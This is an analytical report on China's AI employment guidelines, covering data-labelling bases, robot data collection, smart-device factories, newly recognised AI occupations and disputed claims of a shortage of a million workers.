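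The government can also point to retirements. Gulf Today reported that about 300 million people in China will retire over the next decade. Firms could therefore cut many posts without dismissing anyone, and AI could fill gaps left by the shrinking workforce. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass layoffs, but it is much less reassuring for young people, because a graduate loses a possible opening when a firm automates a retiring clerk's job.

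To address the remaining risk, planning agency official Wang Ruomeng promised closer monitoring, early warnings and a social security system better suited to new kinds of work at a press conference on 3 November, according to Caixin. Monitoring could help with the timing problem if ministries act on the warnings. It would not stop the cycle of lost income, weaker demand and further job losses unless social security also replaced a good part of people's lost income.

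### What they would do instead

Most of the proposals from Cai and others would add to the guidelines, though they put more weight on demand and protection than on AI companies. Cai's most distinctive idea, from a Shanghai speech reported by Yicai, is to build up industries such as services, where demand is elastic but productivity is low, before the shock arrives.

Low productivity is useful here because a given amount of spending supports more jobs. An extra 10 million yuan a year of household spending would support 100 jobs in a service where each worker brings in 100,000 yuan, but only ten in an automated industry where each worker brings in 1 million yuan. Elastic demand matters because people will buy much more of the service if its price falls.

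The difficulty is pay, because a worker who brings in 100,000 yuan cannot earn more than that unless someone else contributes. Cai proposes loosening the link between individual productivity and people's jobs and incomes, so that gains elsewhere in the economy support this work. That would take taxes, subsidies or public employment, and the guidelines offer little of the kind. Task 5 calls for expanding service employment, but also for moving business services up the value chain, where each yuan of sales may support fewer people.

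Older people need more care, but one concern in Farquharson's survey is that ageing will limit effective demand for services, meaning demand from people who can afford to pay. Cai's social security proposals could help. In the Study Times article, he suggests a basic pension for all older people, whether or not they have paid contributions, a gradual move from minimum wages towards living wages, and wider income support for the poor. He wants broad coverage because it is becoming harder to tell whether a person lost work through bad luck or because of a change across the whole economy.

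Wei Qijia, a researcher at the planning agency's State Information Center, favors earlier intervention. At the 22 October seminar, Wei proposed that the state sort new uses of AI by type and regulate unnecessary displacement that brings no gain in social welfare, the Sanlihe studio reported. The state would presumably still allow a robot to take over a dangerous job, but it might restrict a chatbot that saves a company a little money and leaves customers with worse service.

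Wei's proposal goes further than the employment-risk checks in task 7, which do not tell officials to block projects with little social value. Its appeal is that it would target the most wasteful job losses. But officials would have to judge in advance what a technology is worth to society, and firms would have a strong incentive to describe their own projects as beneficial. At the same seminar, Zhao Wen, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a less demanding proposal to lengthen the transition and develop technology that works well with labour.

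Liu Enzhi, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's School of Marxism, told Yicai that social security should give workers a stable income while industries restructure, and should act as a shock absorber for the economy. Of these proposals, this one acts most directly on the demand circle, because people with a secure income can keep spending while they look for work or retrain. It also does not require anyone to predict which new jobs will appear. The unemployment benefit in the guidelines excludes displaced workers who do not meet the existing conditions.

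Money and time are the main obstacles to broader social security. Many of the economists in Farquharson's survey are unsure that China has the tax base for it. Some would rely more on value-added tax, although a higher rate would take money from the consumers the policy is meant to help. Others discuss a "robot tax" on monopoly profits from AI, but worry that it would discourage firms from upgrading. One warns that social security reform could take ten to twenty years, by which time falling prices and weak demand might already be entrenched.

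## Data labelling and device manufacturing in inland China: how many jobs, and how lasting?

Cai Fang wants China to build up labour-intensive services before AI displaces many workers. Task 1 of the guidelines is instead to create jobs in the AI industry's supply chain, with core AI companies in the east and data labelling and smart-device manufacturing inland. Smart devices include phones and glasses with built-in AI.

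Data labelling employs about 140,000 people in seven pilot cities, and the number is probably still rising. But AI now does most of the simple labelling that first went inland, and many of the better-paid jobs are appearing on the coast.

### Why planners expect work to move inland

高 and 向 (2026), in *6.78万亿元 我国数据产业稳健增长*, put China's data industry at 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, with 5.23 trillion of that, or 77 per cent, in the east. Labelling is one of the easier parts of the industry to move inland, because the raw material and the finished product are both computer files, which a company in Shanghai can send to Guizhou, in the south-west, at almost no cost.

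Lower pay elsewhere gives Hangzhou companies a reason to hire data labellers outside the city. A Hangzhou labelling firm told Zhejiang Daily in September 2026 that new staff started at 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a month in the city and earned 3,000 to 4,000 elsewhere. At the midpoints of those ranges, a firm would save 200,000 yuan a month by hiring 100 new labellers outside Hangzhou.

The Shanghai company Benyuan Zhishu (本原智数) opened a branch in Guiyang, Guizhou's capital, in July 2025. The branch manager told reporters that labour was plentiful and fairly cheap, and that the province produced more than 53,000 graduates a year in subjects related to big data, according to the news site 环球网. The branch had 300 staff within six months and planned to pass 1,000 in 2026.

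Electronics companies such as Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, built huge inland plants from about 2010 to find cheaper workers and land. Planners hope that makers of AI devices will do the same, and that more people can find work without migrating to the coast.

Some inland governments want a larger share of the industry than they would get under this division. In western China, Chongqing's government published a plan in July that aims for breakthroughs in core technology and a core "smart economy" industry of more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. Task 1 is only encouragement and guidance, so Chongqing can still compete with Hangzhou for AI developers.

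### From raw data to a finished dataset

Science and Technology Daily's *China Upgrades Data Annotation Sector* (2025) lists the sector's main activities as screening, cleaning, categorising, annotating, labelling and quality inspection.

1. The client sends laser scans and video of roads, with written rules on what to label. The rules have to settle questions such as whether a parked bicycle counts as an obstacle.
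2. Staff or software discard blurred and duplicate files, and hide faces where the client requires it.
3. A manager sorts the remaining files by type of scene and splits them into batches.
4. Labellers draw a box around each object and name it. At Benyuan Zhishu's Guiyang branch, Peng Yadong marks cars, pedestrians and stone bollards.
5. Checkers review the labels and send mistakes back.
6. The firm delivers the files, and the client's engineers train a model on them. If the model then does badly at night, for example, the client may order more night scenes.

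Other labellers judge what AI produces. Zhang Rui, a new employee at a Zhejiang firm, scores AI-made videos on camera movement, lighting, colour and whether objects obey the laws of physics. Engineers use the scores to correct faults such as stiff facial expressions.

AI developers usually buy this work in batches from labelling firms, which may pass part of it to smaller contractors. Many firms pay labellers for each item that passes inspection, sometimes on top of a basic wage. For example, a labeller who draws 1,500 boxes a day at 0.1 yuan each would earn 3,300 yuan over 22 working days. If checkers rejected a tenth of her boxes and she had to redo them without extra pay, she would earn about 3,000 yuan for the same hours.

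Clients now place larger orders and demand greater accuracy. Liu Yuntao, who runs the Hangzhou labelling firm Jinglianwen (景联文), told Zhejiang Daily that a typical labelling base used to have about a hundred people, and that 95 per cent accuracy was good enough. A single order may now need more than a thousand people at once and accuracy above 99 per cent.

### Recording human movement for robots

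Companies pay people to make recordings that show robots how to grip a cup or fold a shirt. Language models could learn from text that people had already put online, but robots have no comparable library of recordings.

The online retailer JD.com has run a robot-data centre in Suqian, in northern Jiangsu, since October 2025. Xinhua's *Glimpse of e-commerce giant JD.com's robot data collection center* (2026) shows staff there doing housework and other tasks in realistic settings. Xinhua's Chinese report also mentions a pharmacy and a robot learning to pour tea. *China recognizes 11 new occupations including embodied intelligence robot technician* (Ma, 2026) includes a picture of a Suqian centre that records images, movements and details of the surroundings together, so that a model can connect what a robot sees with what it should do.

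*00后“数采员”* (宁, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the work, from a similar site in Jiaxing, Zhejiang. A collector puts on virtual-reality goggles and holds a pair of mechanical grippers, and the robot copies her arm movements as she folds clothes or arranges flowers. She has to unlearn small, unconscious fidgets, because the robot would copy those too. The site has nearly 300 collectors, most in their twenties or younger and from vocational colleges.

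A cheaper method records people without using a robot. In Tai'an, a city in Shandong, 60-year-old Hou Peifang straps a camera to her head and folds laundry for ten minutes, Xinhua reported in October. Software tracks her finger joints, and other workers process and label the recording. Hou likes the job because she can stay at home and look after children. Local labour authorities helped match residents with the company, and nearly 500 have trained as collectors since the project arrived in April.

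Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong are all eastern provinces, so robot data work is not an inland speciality, but inland Guizhou is competing for it. The state broadcaster CCTV showed small cameras recording people's movements in factories in Huishui county, and staff in the Gui'an development zone operating dozens of robots in logistics settings.

### The national bases

In 2024 the National Data Administration, a body under the planning agency, assigned seven cities to build data-labelling bases: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. Only Chengdu, Hefei, Changsha and Datong are in China's official central and western regions. Shenyang is in the north-east, and Haikou and Baoding are in eastern provinces.

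The main national support policy dates from January 2025, when four ministries and agencies set a target of more than 20 per cent annual growth for the industry to 2027. *四部门:到2027年数据标注产业规模大幅跃升,年均复合增长率超过20%* (闻) reports that they wanted government bodies to buy labelling services and list public data that needs labelling. They also promised to cultivate leading firms and help smaller ones find staff and finance. Government orders matter most for employment, because labelling bases without customers will not hire many people, even if their offices are cheap.

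Local governments provide buildings for data companies. Xinyu, a small industrial city in the central province of Jiangxi, has 50,000 square metres of incubator space for them. It opened a base with the technology company Baidu in 2022 and now has more than 40 labelling and data-service firms with over 5,000 jobs, according to the city government.

In August 2026 the National Data Administration added 32 cities to the programme, including Xinyu. Officials count 39 cities in all, but the Hunan news site Rednet reported that Changsha is in both batches, so there are at most 38 different cities. The new batch concentrates on particular industries. Changsha will label data about construction machinery, and Xinyu has specialised in steel and battery materials. The programme has also spread further along the coast, to Fuzhou and Xiamen.

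The latest official employment figure covers only the original seven. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reported that they employed about 140,000 people in labelling and had labelled more than 119 petabytes (119 million gigabytes) of data by the end of June.

That workforce is large for a young industry but small for China, equal to about 0.03 per cent of urban employment, or 1.1 per cent of the number of students expected to graduate in 2026. If each of the 32 new places created as many jobs as Xinyu, they would employ about 160,000 people in total. Even then, labelling could transform a small city's job market without much effect on national unemployment.

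### Pay, conditions and prospects

A wage of 3,000 to 4,000 yuan can be attractive in a town with few employers, especially to someone who would otherwise leave home, but it's much less attractive to a displaced office worker. The ShanghaiTech researchers found that AI was squeezing entry-level clerical posts that paid 5,000 to 8,000 yuan. Someone who moves from a 5,000-yuan post to a labelling job at 3,500 yuan takes a 30 per cent pay cut. Cai fears that such losses will weaken demand.

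Home recording pays even less. Zhu Chuanzhen, a 59-year-old collector in Tai'an, told Xinhua that she earned a little over 1,000 yuan a month and was satisfied, after several jobs with unstable incomes. Xinhua does not report her hours, so her hourly pay could be reasonable or very low. This is useful extra money for a retired person or a carer, but a young graduate could not support a household on it.

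Farquharson found people on social media complaining that work as a data annotator or AI trainer (the official occupation that includes labelling) was low-paid and repetitive, with few chances of promotion. Some said employers did not value their training certificates. People with a grievance are more likely to post, so these complaints do not show how common the problems are.

State media choose happier cases, such as Yang Huiqin, a graduate in Jiaxing who rose from collector to team leader to project planner in six months. Her promotion shows that a fast-growing site can offer a career to some of its first recruits. But if each planner and team leader oversees a dozen or more collectors, most collectors cannot be promoted unless the workforce keeps growing or many people leave.

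Neither the complaints nor the success stories include a turnover rate. The government could use its planned survey of AI and employment to find out how long labellers stay, what they earn per hour and what job they take next.

### Is the total amount of work growing?

AI has already taken over much of the entry-level labelling. Zhang Wei, a professor at Zhejiang University, told Zhejiang Daily that models can do most basic labelling, such as telling a tree from a car. At leading Chinese firms, people alone handle about 10 to 30 per cent of the labelling business, people and models together handle 50 to 70 per cent, and models alone handle the rest.

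Labelling done partly by software still employs people, though fewer for each dataset. Liu says his company's own software and technical support have more than tripled its labelling efficiency. If every firm did the same, the industry would need more than three times as many orders to keep the same number of workers.

Orders are growing. The total labelled in the seven cities was just over 85 petabytes at the end of 2025 (高, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*), so it rose by about 40 per cent in six months. But petabytes are a poor measure of labour. An hour of high-definition video takes up as much space as thousands of books, so a shift from text to robot video could multiply the petabytes without adding any labellers.

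Headcounts are more informative. Guizhou had just over 10,000 labellers in December 2025. By August 2026, CCTV put the workforce of the province's 135 data collection and labelling firms at more than 16,000. Some of the increase may come from also counting people who record data. Still, the figures suggest that employment was growing even as models took over simple tasks, as do Benyuan Zhishu's expansion and a Hangzhou firm that had hired over 30 graduates and could not keep up with its orders.

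A National Data Administration plan from June 2026 calls for labelling to shift from mainly human work to joint work by people and machines, with experts closely involved. The January 2025 policy also called for more "intelligentization", in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Better tools should make Chinese AI more competitive but do not guarantee more work for labellers.

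The labelling industry could meet its sales targets without employing more people. 环球网's *国家首次系统谋划 这一新兴产业年均复合增长率将超20%* reported an estimate of about 80 billion yuan for the industry in 2023. Growth of 20 per cent a year would roughly double that, to 166 billion yuan in 2027, but clients could spend the extra money on labelling by doctors and lawyers, who cost several times as much as ordinary labellers.

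Robot data is the best hope for a new wave of less specialised work. People in the industry told Zhejiang Daily that a general-purpose robot model needs about ten million hours of high-quality recordings of real physical interaction, and that the world had only 500,000 hours at the start of 2026. Guizhou aims to produce a million hours within three years.

The number of jobs those totals imply depends on how much work each hour of data takes. Suppose a collector produces 1,000 usable hours of data a year, each hour of data takes five hours to label and check, and a labeller works 2,000 hours a year.

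| Goal | Recording (worker-years) | Labelling and checking (worker-years) | Total (worker-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guizhou's million hours | 1,000 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| The other 9.5 million hours needed worldwide | 9,500 | 23,750 | 33,250 |

On these invented but fairly generous assumptions, meeting Guizhou's goal would employ about 1,200 people for three years. Filling the worldwide gap would take the seven cities' labellers about three months. Even if each recorded hour took 20 hours to label, they would need less than a year.

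The real total could be several times higher. Companies often keep their data private, so rivals will record the same tasks again, and new robot designs may need new recordings. Ten million hours may also be too few. Liu says that raising a model's ability from 90 to 91 per cent can take a thousand times as much data as raising it from zero to 60 per cent. But robot companies also have a strong incentive to automate the labelling, and to use fewer human demonstrations once robots can learn from their own work. Mass employment in recording therefore looks likely to be temporary.

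### Who can do the new work

Inland workers can do some of this work. Recording housework takes little formal education, and the older residents of Tai'an learned to use the camera and a smartphone with some training. Specialist labelling is harder, but inland China also has skilled workers. Chengdu, Hefei and Changsha have strong universities, and a former steelworker in Xinyu may be better at spotting flaws in sheet metal than a literature graduate in Shanghai.

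The focus on local industries in the second batch of bases is therefore sensible. Cheap labour gives a city little protection when a model can do the same task for less. Knowledge of steel or construction machinery is harder for rivals to copy, and local manufacturers can be the first customers.

Coastal cities are competing for this work too. Hangzhou, where wages are higher, opened a base for advanced labelling in June 2026 and has attracted more than 20 companies. Some of the new recruits studied film, animation, Chinese or physics. Elsewhere in the city, hospital doctors label medical records and scans. Half the core researchers at DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI developer, work on data labelling, according to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. If labellers need daily contact with model designers, companies are unlikely to move the work to a distant province to save 2,000 yuan a month.

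Official selection rules may widen the gap. Yicai reported that the June plan reserves new pilot zones for places with strong innovation, a good existing base and distinctive industries. Those rules should produce better datasets, but they favour Changsha over a poor county that has little besides available workers. Some young people are also going to where the work is. The interns in Jiaxing include students from a vocational college in Zhengzhou, the capital of inland Henan.

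Partnerships between regions could spread the benefits. In October ten cities in Jiangsu and Anhui formed an alliance to share labelling platforms and recognise each other's data standards, CCTV reported. A client in Nanjing could send work to Wuhu, in central China, without checking it against a different standard. The companies will decide whether Wuhu gets the skilled part of an order or only the routine work.

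### Smart-device factories

Under the plan, device manufacturing could employ far more people than data labelling, but there is less evidence about it. The guidelines set no conditions on how automated the factories should be.

Device plants vary widely in how many workers they employ. Foxconn's iPhone complex in Zhengzhou had about 200,000 workers in 2022, more than all the labellers in the seven pilot cities today. Its workforce rises before a new phone goes on sale and falls afterwards, so many of the jobs are temporary. Xiaomi, by contrast, opened a highly automated phone factory in Beijing in 2024 with a stated capacity of ten million phones a year. A province that attracts a plant like Xiaomi's may gain a lot of output and tax revenue but relatively few assembly jobs.

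The adoption targets in the AI Plus initiative should keep demand for devices strong for a few years, although they also cover AI agents, which are software and create no assembly work. Once nearly everyone who wants a device has one, factories will depend more on replacements and exports.

Lower inland wages give factories some reason to keep workers rather than automate. A machine that costs 200,000 yuan and replaces one worker pays for itself in two and a half years if the worker costs 80,000 yuan a year, but in four years at an inland factory where the worker costs 50,000. If the price of the machine halves, the inland factory recovers its money in two years.

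Labelling could help robots compete sooner for the assembly jobs that task 1 is meant to bring inland. 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of datasets wanted by the capital's industry bureau, includes recordings of hands at work for uses such as industrial assembly. The people filming factory work in Guizhou are helping to train such robots.

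## New occupations: does official recognition create jobs?

On 9 September 2026, the labour ministry recognised "embodied-intelligence robot technician" as an occupation, giving an official job title to people who teach robots tasks such as folding shirts. Embodied intelligence is the usual Chinese term for AI that controls a physical body, such as a robot. Task 4 of the guidelines aims to produce more such titles, faster. Under it, ministries should develop new occupations around the large-scale use of AI, publish standards for them, and expand demand for existing ones. The General Office also encourages local governments to offer skill-level certification, a graded certificate of practical skill, without delay, alongside new AI fields for professional titles.

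Recognition can help people train for a job and find one. But the ministry only recognises work that a fair number of people already do, so a new title partly records jobs that employers have created.

### The three occupations in the guidelines

A digital management specialist runs a company's staffing and workflows on workplace software. An AI engineering technician develops AI algorithms and systems. Task 4 names both alongside AI trainer, but all three occupations are at least six years old.

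| Occupation | Recognition | National standard | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital management specialist | April 2019 | 2021 | Junior, intermediate, senior |
| AI engineering technician | April 2019 | 2021 | Junior, intermediate, senior |
| AI trainer | February 2020 | 2021 | 5 (lowest) to 1 |

Cheng's *13 new professions added to national occupation list* (2019) reported the first batch of new occupations on 3 April 2019. People's Daily Online's *New-collar jobs bring new momentum for China’s economic development* (2020) lists digital managers in that batch. 人力资源和社会保障部's 2021 standards for digital managers, *数字化管理师国家职业技术技能标准（2021年版）*, and AI engineering technicians, *人工智能工程技术人员国家职业技术技能标准（2021年版）*, both cite the same 2019 ministry notice. AI trainer followed in a batch of 16 on 25 February 2020, according to Cheng's *16 new professions recognized by HR, Social Security ministry* (2020).

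Officials sometimes mix up these dates. Wu Liduo, who heads the ministry's vocational skills department, counted AI trainers among the 72 occupations added between 2021 and 2025, according to *China to expand training for new occupations as industries evolve* (Guo Yiming, 2026). But the occupation was added under the previous five-year plan, though its standard dates from 2021.

These three occupations were recognized long enough ago that most of any effect of recognition should have appeared by now. If demand for AI trainers grows in 2027, it will more likely be because more companies are building and using AI.

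Companies can also have commercial reasons for wanting an occupation recognised. DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, organised the drafting of the standard for digital management specialists, and other Alibaba companies helped write it. A firm that sells office software gains when its customers employ people trained to run it. Some of those customers may need a specialist, while others may give the title to an office manager who was already doing the work.

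### From proposal to exam

*19个职业上新 换个赛道拼一拼?* (2024) explains that, in official usage, a new occupation is work that already has a workforce of some size and needs its own skills but is missing from the official classification. The first edition of that classification, in 1999, had 1,838 occupations. The latest edition dates from 2022, and the ministry adds batches of new occupations between editions.

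1. The ministry invites proposals each year. Companies submit most of them, an official told CCTV, because new kinds of work start inside companies. Industry authorities and associations submit others.
2. The applicant fills in a form. On the version that Shenzhen's labour bureau uses, the applicant defines the work, lists its main tasks and tools, and explains how it differs from similar occupations. The applicant also gives the national headcount, recent supply and demand, typical pay and the main employers, with statements from those employers' personnel departments.
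3. Experts review the case.
4. The ministry seeks comments and publishes a list for public consultation. In July 2026 it proposed 12 occupations, as China Daily's *China set to unveil 12 new occupations as emerging industries fuel job creation* (2026) reported. The final list had 11.
5. The ministry and other departments approve and publish the occupation. An entry from an earlier batch shows the result: a numerical code, a one-sentence definition and a list of main tasks, with an "S" if the occupation is digital.
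6. Companies, research institutes and other experts write a national standard, which sets out what a worker should know and be able to do at each level.
7. Schools and training firms build courses on the standard, and approved bodies start to hold exams.

The last two steps can take years. Shanghai's Xuhui district, which runs one of the best-documented programmes for AI trainers, dates its first certificate to October 2024, more than four and a half years after recognition. The ministry is trying to move faster. It had issued 56 standards in 2026 by early October and plans to write or revise more than 200 between 2026 and 2030.

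A province can start writing standards for a new occupation without waiting for a national batch. In 2025 Shanghai's labour bureau invited proposals for skilled occupations missing from the national classification, in fields such as AI, chips and biomedicine. The city's assessment centre has experts examine each proposal, then asks the ministry for its opinion and publishes the proposal for comment. If the ministry agrees, Shanghai adds the occupation to its own list of those that need standards.

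### The eighth batch

The September announcement was the eighth since 2019. It contained 11 occupations and 23 specialties, which are narrower job types listed under an occupation, and brought the number of new occupations to 121, according to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026). Many of these jobs have little to do with AI. Besides the robot technician, the 11 occupations include digital twin engineer, sports data analyst, hydrogen fuel cell maker and incense artisan. The specialties include community worker, low-altitude logistics operator, ice sculptor and AI agent developer, someone who builds software that carries out tasks on its own.

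The robot technician's duties overlap with the data-collection work described in the previous section, but technicians also adjust models, install hardware and software, and keep robots running. CCTV Finance visited a team of about 50 in Beijing whose members had studied subjects including design, computing, education and languages, so the occupation is not limited to engineers.

News reports give two totals for digital occupations, 58 and 113, and CCTV used both in one report. The first counts only new occupations: 58 of the 121 added since 2019 are digital, or 48 per cent, as 央视新闻's *11个新职业、23个新工种，正式发布* (2026) shows. The second counts digital occupations across the whole classification. The 2022 edition marked 97 occupations as digital, including some that weren't added in recent batches, and later batches raised the total to 113.

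Green occupations also have two counts, 20 among the 121 new occupations and 142 in the whole classification. Taking 113 as the number of new digital occupations nearly doubles the true figure. Both totals count occupations, not workers, so an occupation counts once whether it has ten thousand people or a million.

### What changes for a worker, a school and an employer

Workers in a newly recognised occupation become eligible for related government support, including subsidised courses. Once exams begin, they can earn a certificate, and Wu says the ministry wants a clearer path from certification to employment, promotion and higher pay. Recognition does not entitle workers to a job or a particular wage.

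She does not legally need the certificate either. In a 2017 notice, the ministry limited compulsory qualifications to occupations that affect matters such as national security, public safety or health, and barred officials from tying other qualifications to employment. That keeps entry open to a displaced clerk who cannot afford an exam course, but it also means that the certificate's value depends on employers.

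Official recognition of an occupation gives schools a standard to teach to. Under a notice from 人力资源社会保障部 (2021), technical schools should revise their lists of subjects and add programmes that match new occupations. But the syllabus may quickly become outdated. The 2021 standard for AI trainers came out before chatbots built on large language models were in general use, so Xuhui's course adds newer subjects such as AI agents and writing code with AI.

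The standard gives employers a ready-made description of the job and of what to expect at each level, but they still make the hiring decisions. Companies with official approval can also assess their own staff.

Unlike skill certificates, professional titles are ranks for professional and technical staff, such as engineers. Employers use them to decide pay and promotion. Digital management specialists and AI engineering technicians count as professional and technical staff, while AI trainers belong to the service occupations and usually take the skill-level exam.

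Provinces have some say in which fields get their own professional titles. In 2022 Chongqing's labour bureau set conditions for titles in digital technology, with five ranks from technician to full senior engineer, open to staff of companies and public institutions across the city. Under national guidance from 2019, reviewers are to base their criteria on the occupational classification and rely less on degrees, seniority and published papers. Under task 4, another province could add an AI field in the same way. A self-taught AI engineer who might previously have had to apply under electronics could then present the systems she has built to reviewers who understand them. A promotion may raise her pay, but it does not change the number of jobs at her firm.

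### AI trainer as a worked example

According to the Global Times, the 2021 standard defines an AI trainer as someone who uses training software to manage data, set an algorithm's parameters, design how people interact with an AI product and test its performance. Pan Feiyang, who does the job at JD.com, described training a chatbot from scratch until it could converse normally with people. Xie Ya, who works at a Beijing laboratory, labels speech and text that the AI cannot yet recognise, adds the answers to a knowledge base and adjusts the model when it makes mistakes.

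The same occupation can include both data labelling, such as drawing boxes around cars, and redesigning a customer-service system. Local governments sometimes test the simpler work separately. Guangdong's data-labelling exam covers basic computing, networks, statistics and machine learning, followed by practical tasks such as outlining cells and marking number plates.

Shanghai's AI industry association examines candidates at levels 5, 4 and 3 and issues the certificates. Candidates must be at least 16 and meet the standard's conditions on education and experience. They can apply alone or through a school, and take the theory and practical papers on the same day. The association holds exams monthly if at least 30 people sign up. Someone who fails one paper can resit it within two years.

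On 6 May 2026, a man wrote to Hunan's provincial government that his employer would dismiss him at the end of the month. He wanted to work in AI and asked where in Zhuzhou or Changsha he could train and take the certification exam. Hunan's labour department replied on 21 May with instructions for searching a national database of approved assessment bodies, and told him to choose one and contact it himself. The reply did not mention any job vacancies.

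Xuhui tries to connect the training to employers. SenseTime and other AI companies helped build its programme, which had provided training 8,935 times and issued 5,193 certificates by October 2026, according to 上海人力资源和社会保障's *用工显著缺口！徐汇人工智能训练师相关岗位平均薪资提升近50%* (2026). The programme had also supplied more than 1,600 workers, over 1,000 of them from central and western China, to leading AI companies in the city.

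Even if all 1,600 held the certificate, they would equal only about 31 per cent of the certificates issued. Many students already have jobs, so the figure does not show how many failed to find work. Students on one course included a brand manager of nearly 50, a former auditor and a newspaper proofreader who hoped to train a model on common errors. Shanghai's Labour Daily found a similar mix at a trade-union night school, where an AI trainer course filled up as soon as booking opened. Most students there were employed, were aged 25 to 50 and had never studied computing.

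The bureau says average pay for related jobs has risen by nearly 50 per cent. Its main example is a chemical engineering graduate from Yunnan, surnamed Lin, whose job applications had gone unanswered. After almost a month of training, she joined a Shanghai company at 13,000 yuan a month, cleaning and sorting chemical data for a laboratory AI model. That was 50 per cent more than she had expected and more than three times the usual wage for inland data labelling.

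Lin probably got the job largely because of her degree. The company needed someone who understood chemistry, and few people who pass the AI trainer exam do. Her case is good evidence that a short course can turn an unwanted specialism into one employers want, but much weaker evidence of what the certificate would do for someone without her degree.

### How recognition could add jobs

According to *11个新职业发布 开辟就业新空间*, a Xinhua report by 张 and 王 (2026), new occupations are a rich source of job growth. The effect of recognition is probably smaller, because the ministry recognises an occupation only when its workforce has reached a certain size and its prospects are good. JD.com's centre in Suqian had been making robot data for about eleven months when the ministry recognised robot technicians on 9 September, so recognition did not create the jobs already there.

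Some newly recognised work also saves labour. Hu Changjiang, an industrial product digital modeller in Dalian, told CCTV Finance that measuring a part used to take three or four days by hand and now takes him three or four hours with a scanner. Assuming eight-hour days, scanning takes about an eighth of the time, so his employer would have to measure about eight times as many parts to need the same hours of work. It may well do so, because scanning also reaches cavities that hand tools miss. But his company makes automated grinding lines, which replace manual work, so the wider effect on jobs could be negative.

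A better argument for recognition is that it helps workers and employers find each other. Without a shared title, one firm advertises for a "robot teacher", another for a "data engineer" and a third for a "field operator", and a graduate may not realise that all three want the same skills. A standard gives employers and workers common terms for the job, and a certificate helps a manager who cannot judge the skills herself. Experts quoted in the Economic Information Daily make this argument, and want training and assessment rules to come out alongside each new occupation.

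Suppose employers in a city open 1,200 posts for robot technicians each year and take three months to fill each one. On average, 300 posts are empty at any time. If certificates cut the search to two months, 200 are empty and 100 more people work as technicians. That is a real gain, but employment will rise further only if searches become shorter still or employers open more posts. Some of the 100 will also have left other jobs, which their old employers may not fill.

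The gain would be larger if a lack of trained staff were holding the industry back. A robot company with too few technicians to install its orders might hire ten more, and then also need more people in sales and assembly. This is why officials and state media emphasize talent shortages so much.

### The shortage of one million people

The most striking of these claims is that embodied AI in China is short of a million people. In August, Hangzhou's City Express reported that the shortage of people with a mix of embodied-AI skills had reached "the million level", citing only an estimate based on research. On 9 September, CCTV said, without giving a source, that the industry's shortage had reached one million. By 25 November, CCTV Finance was reporting a shortage of more than a million across over 20 new robot-related occupations and specialties.

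None of these reports identifies who made the estimate or what they counted. A million could mean jobs that employers are trying to fill now, which would be a shortage in the ordinary sense, or workers the industry would need in some future year if it grew as planned. Without a stated method, the change from "the million level" to "more than a million" in three months doesn't show that the gap grew.

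Shortage figures can come from old forecasts of growth in demand. At the opening of a robot training base in July, the scientist Liu Sheng cited an expected shortage of 4.5 million people in advanced machine tools and robots in 2025, Yicai reported. The same number appears in a government plan for manufacturing staff from the mid-2010s. Its planners forecast a need for 9 million workers in 2025 and subtracted the 4.5 million employed in 2015. The difference is the forecast growth in demand over ten years, which would equal a shortage only if the workforce had not grown at all in that time.

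CCTV's September report used a different method for inspectors of electric and other new-energy vehicles. It compared 43.97 million vehicles on the road with fewer than 100,000 experienced technicians who hold certificates, or about 440 vehicles per technician. This shows a lack of certificates, but it doesn't count the mechanics who repair these cars well without one.

Evidence on the robot industry makes a million current vacancies hard to believe. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, counted 405 Chinese companies connected with embodied AI in October 2026. If all the vacancies were at those companies, each would have an average of about 2,500. Businesses that use robots also need technicians, but the academy found that practical use lagged far behind shipments. Education and research bodies accounted for 55.5 per cent of publicly disclosed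 winning bids in the first half of the year, and industrial and technology companies for 21.1 per cent. Many robots served as greeters in showrooms or performed at events, and some were switched on for fewer than ten days a month.

Cost is the main obstacle. The academy put the yearly cost of running one humanoid or wheeled robot at 500,000 to 700,000 yuan, far more than an employer pays a person in most jobs. If a million technicians each looked after one robot, the robots would cost at least 500 billion yuan a year to run. If each technician looked after several, the total would be several times higher.

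Hiring is nevertheless growing quickly. The recruitment platform Maimai's index of embodied-AI hiring rose about fifteenfold in the year to early 2026, the Yangcheng Evening News reported. Average pay in the industry was 62,000 yuan a month, up 5 per cent. With pay that high, most of the demand must be for highly educated engineers, who can't be trained in a short course. A 5 per cent rise is also modest for an industry with a desperate shortage, though a large number of junior vacancies could have held the average down. CCTV reported that demand for the technicians themselves rose 30 per cent over a year, but that figure is hard to interpret without a starting number.

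There is probably a real but more modest shortage. Wu Jiawen, of Guangdong's AI and robotics association, said the industry lacked people who could train robots and keep them working in real settings. Yang Jiandang of Zhejiang University told the City Express that the industry has enough people who publish papers but too few who can make a robot work reliably, especially in dangerous inspections and in guiding visitors. New titles and exams suit this kind of gap well. But a Chinese government report translated by CSET (2020) had already concluded that demand for AI professionals exceeded supply, and the complaints have continued through six years of new occupations.

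### Whether employers value the certificates

The Shanghai bureau calls the AI trainer certificate a plus for job seekers, and its examples give that claim limited support. Two graduates of one university found work at chip companies after taking the course, one in data analysis and testing and the other as a trainee in data processing. Their employers seem to have treated the certificate as a useful extra for a data job. The bureau does not compare graduates with similar degrees who did and did not take the exam, which would be a fair test.

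The grades may not help employers much either. Of Xuhui's 5,193 certificates, 4,957, or 95 per cent, are at level 3, the highest that the city's AI association examines, so two certified applicants will usually have the same grade. Xuhui's companies have partly solved this by adding their own certification, based on real projects, to the official one. This suggests that they cannot judge applicants well enough from the official exam alone.

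Robot technicians could face a confusing choice of certificates. A training centre that opened in Hangzhou in August plans to offer a national skill-level certificate, another linked to the industry ministry, and one from the robot maker Unitree. Students will probably start with a fourth, a provincial certificate in operating humanoid robot guides, which was still awaiting approval. A museum that needs a robot guide may value this certificate highly, but a factory probably won't.

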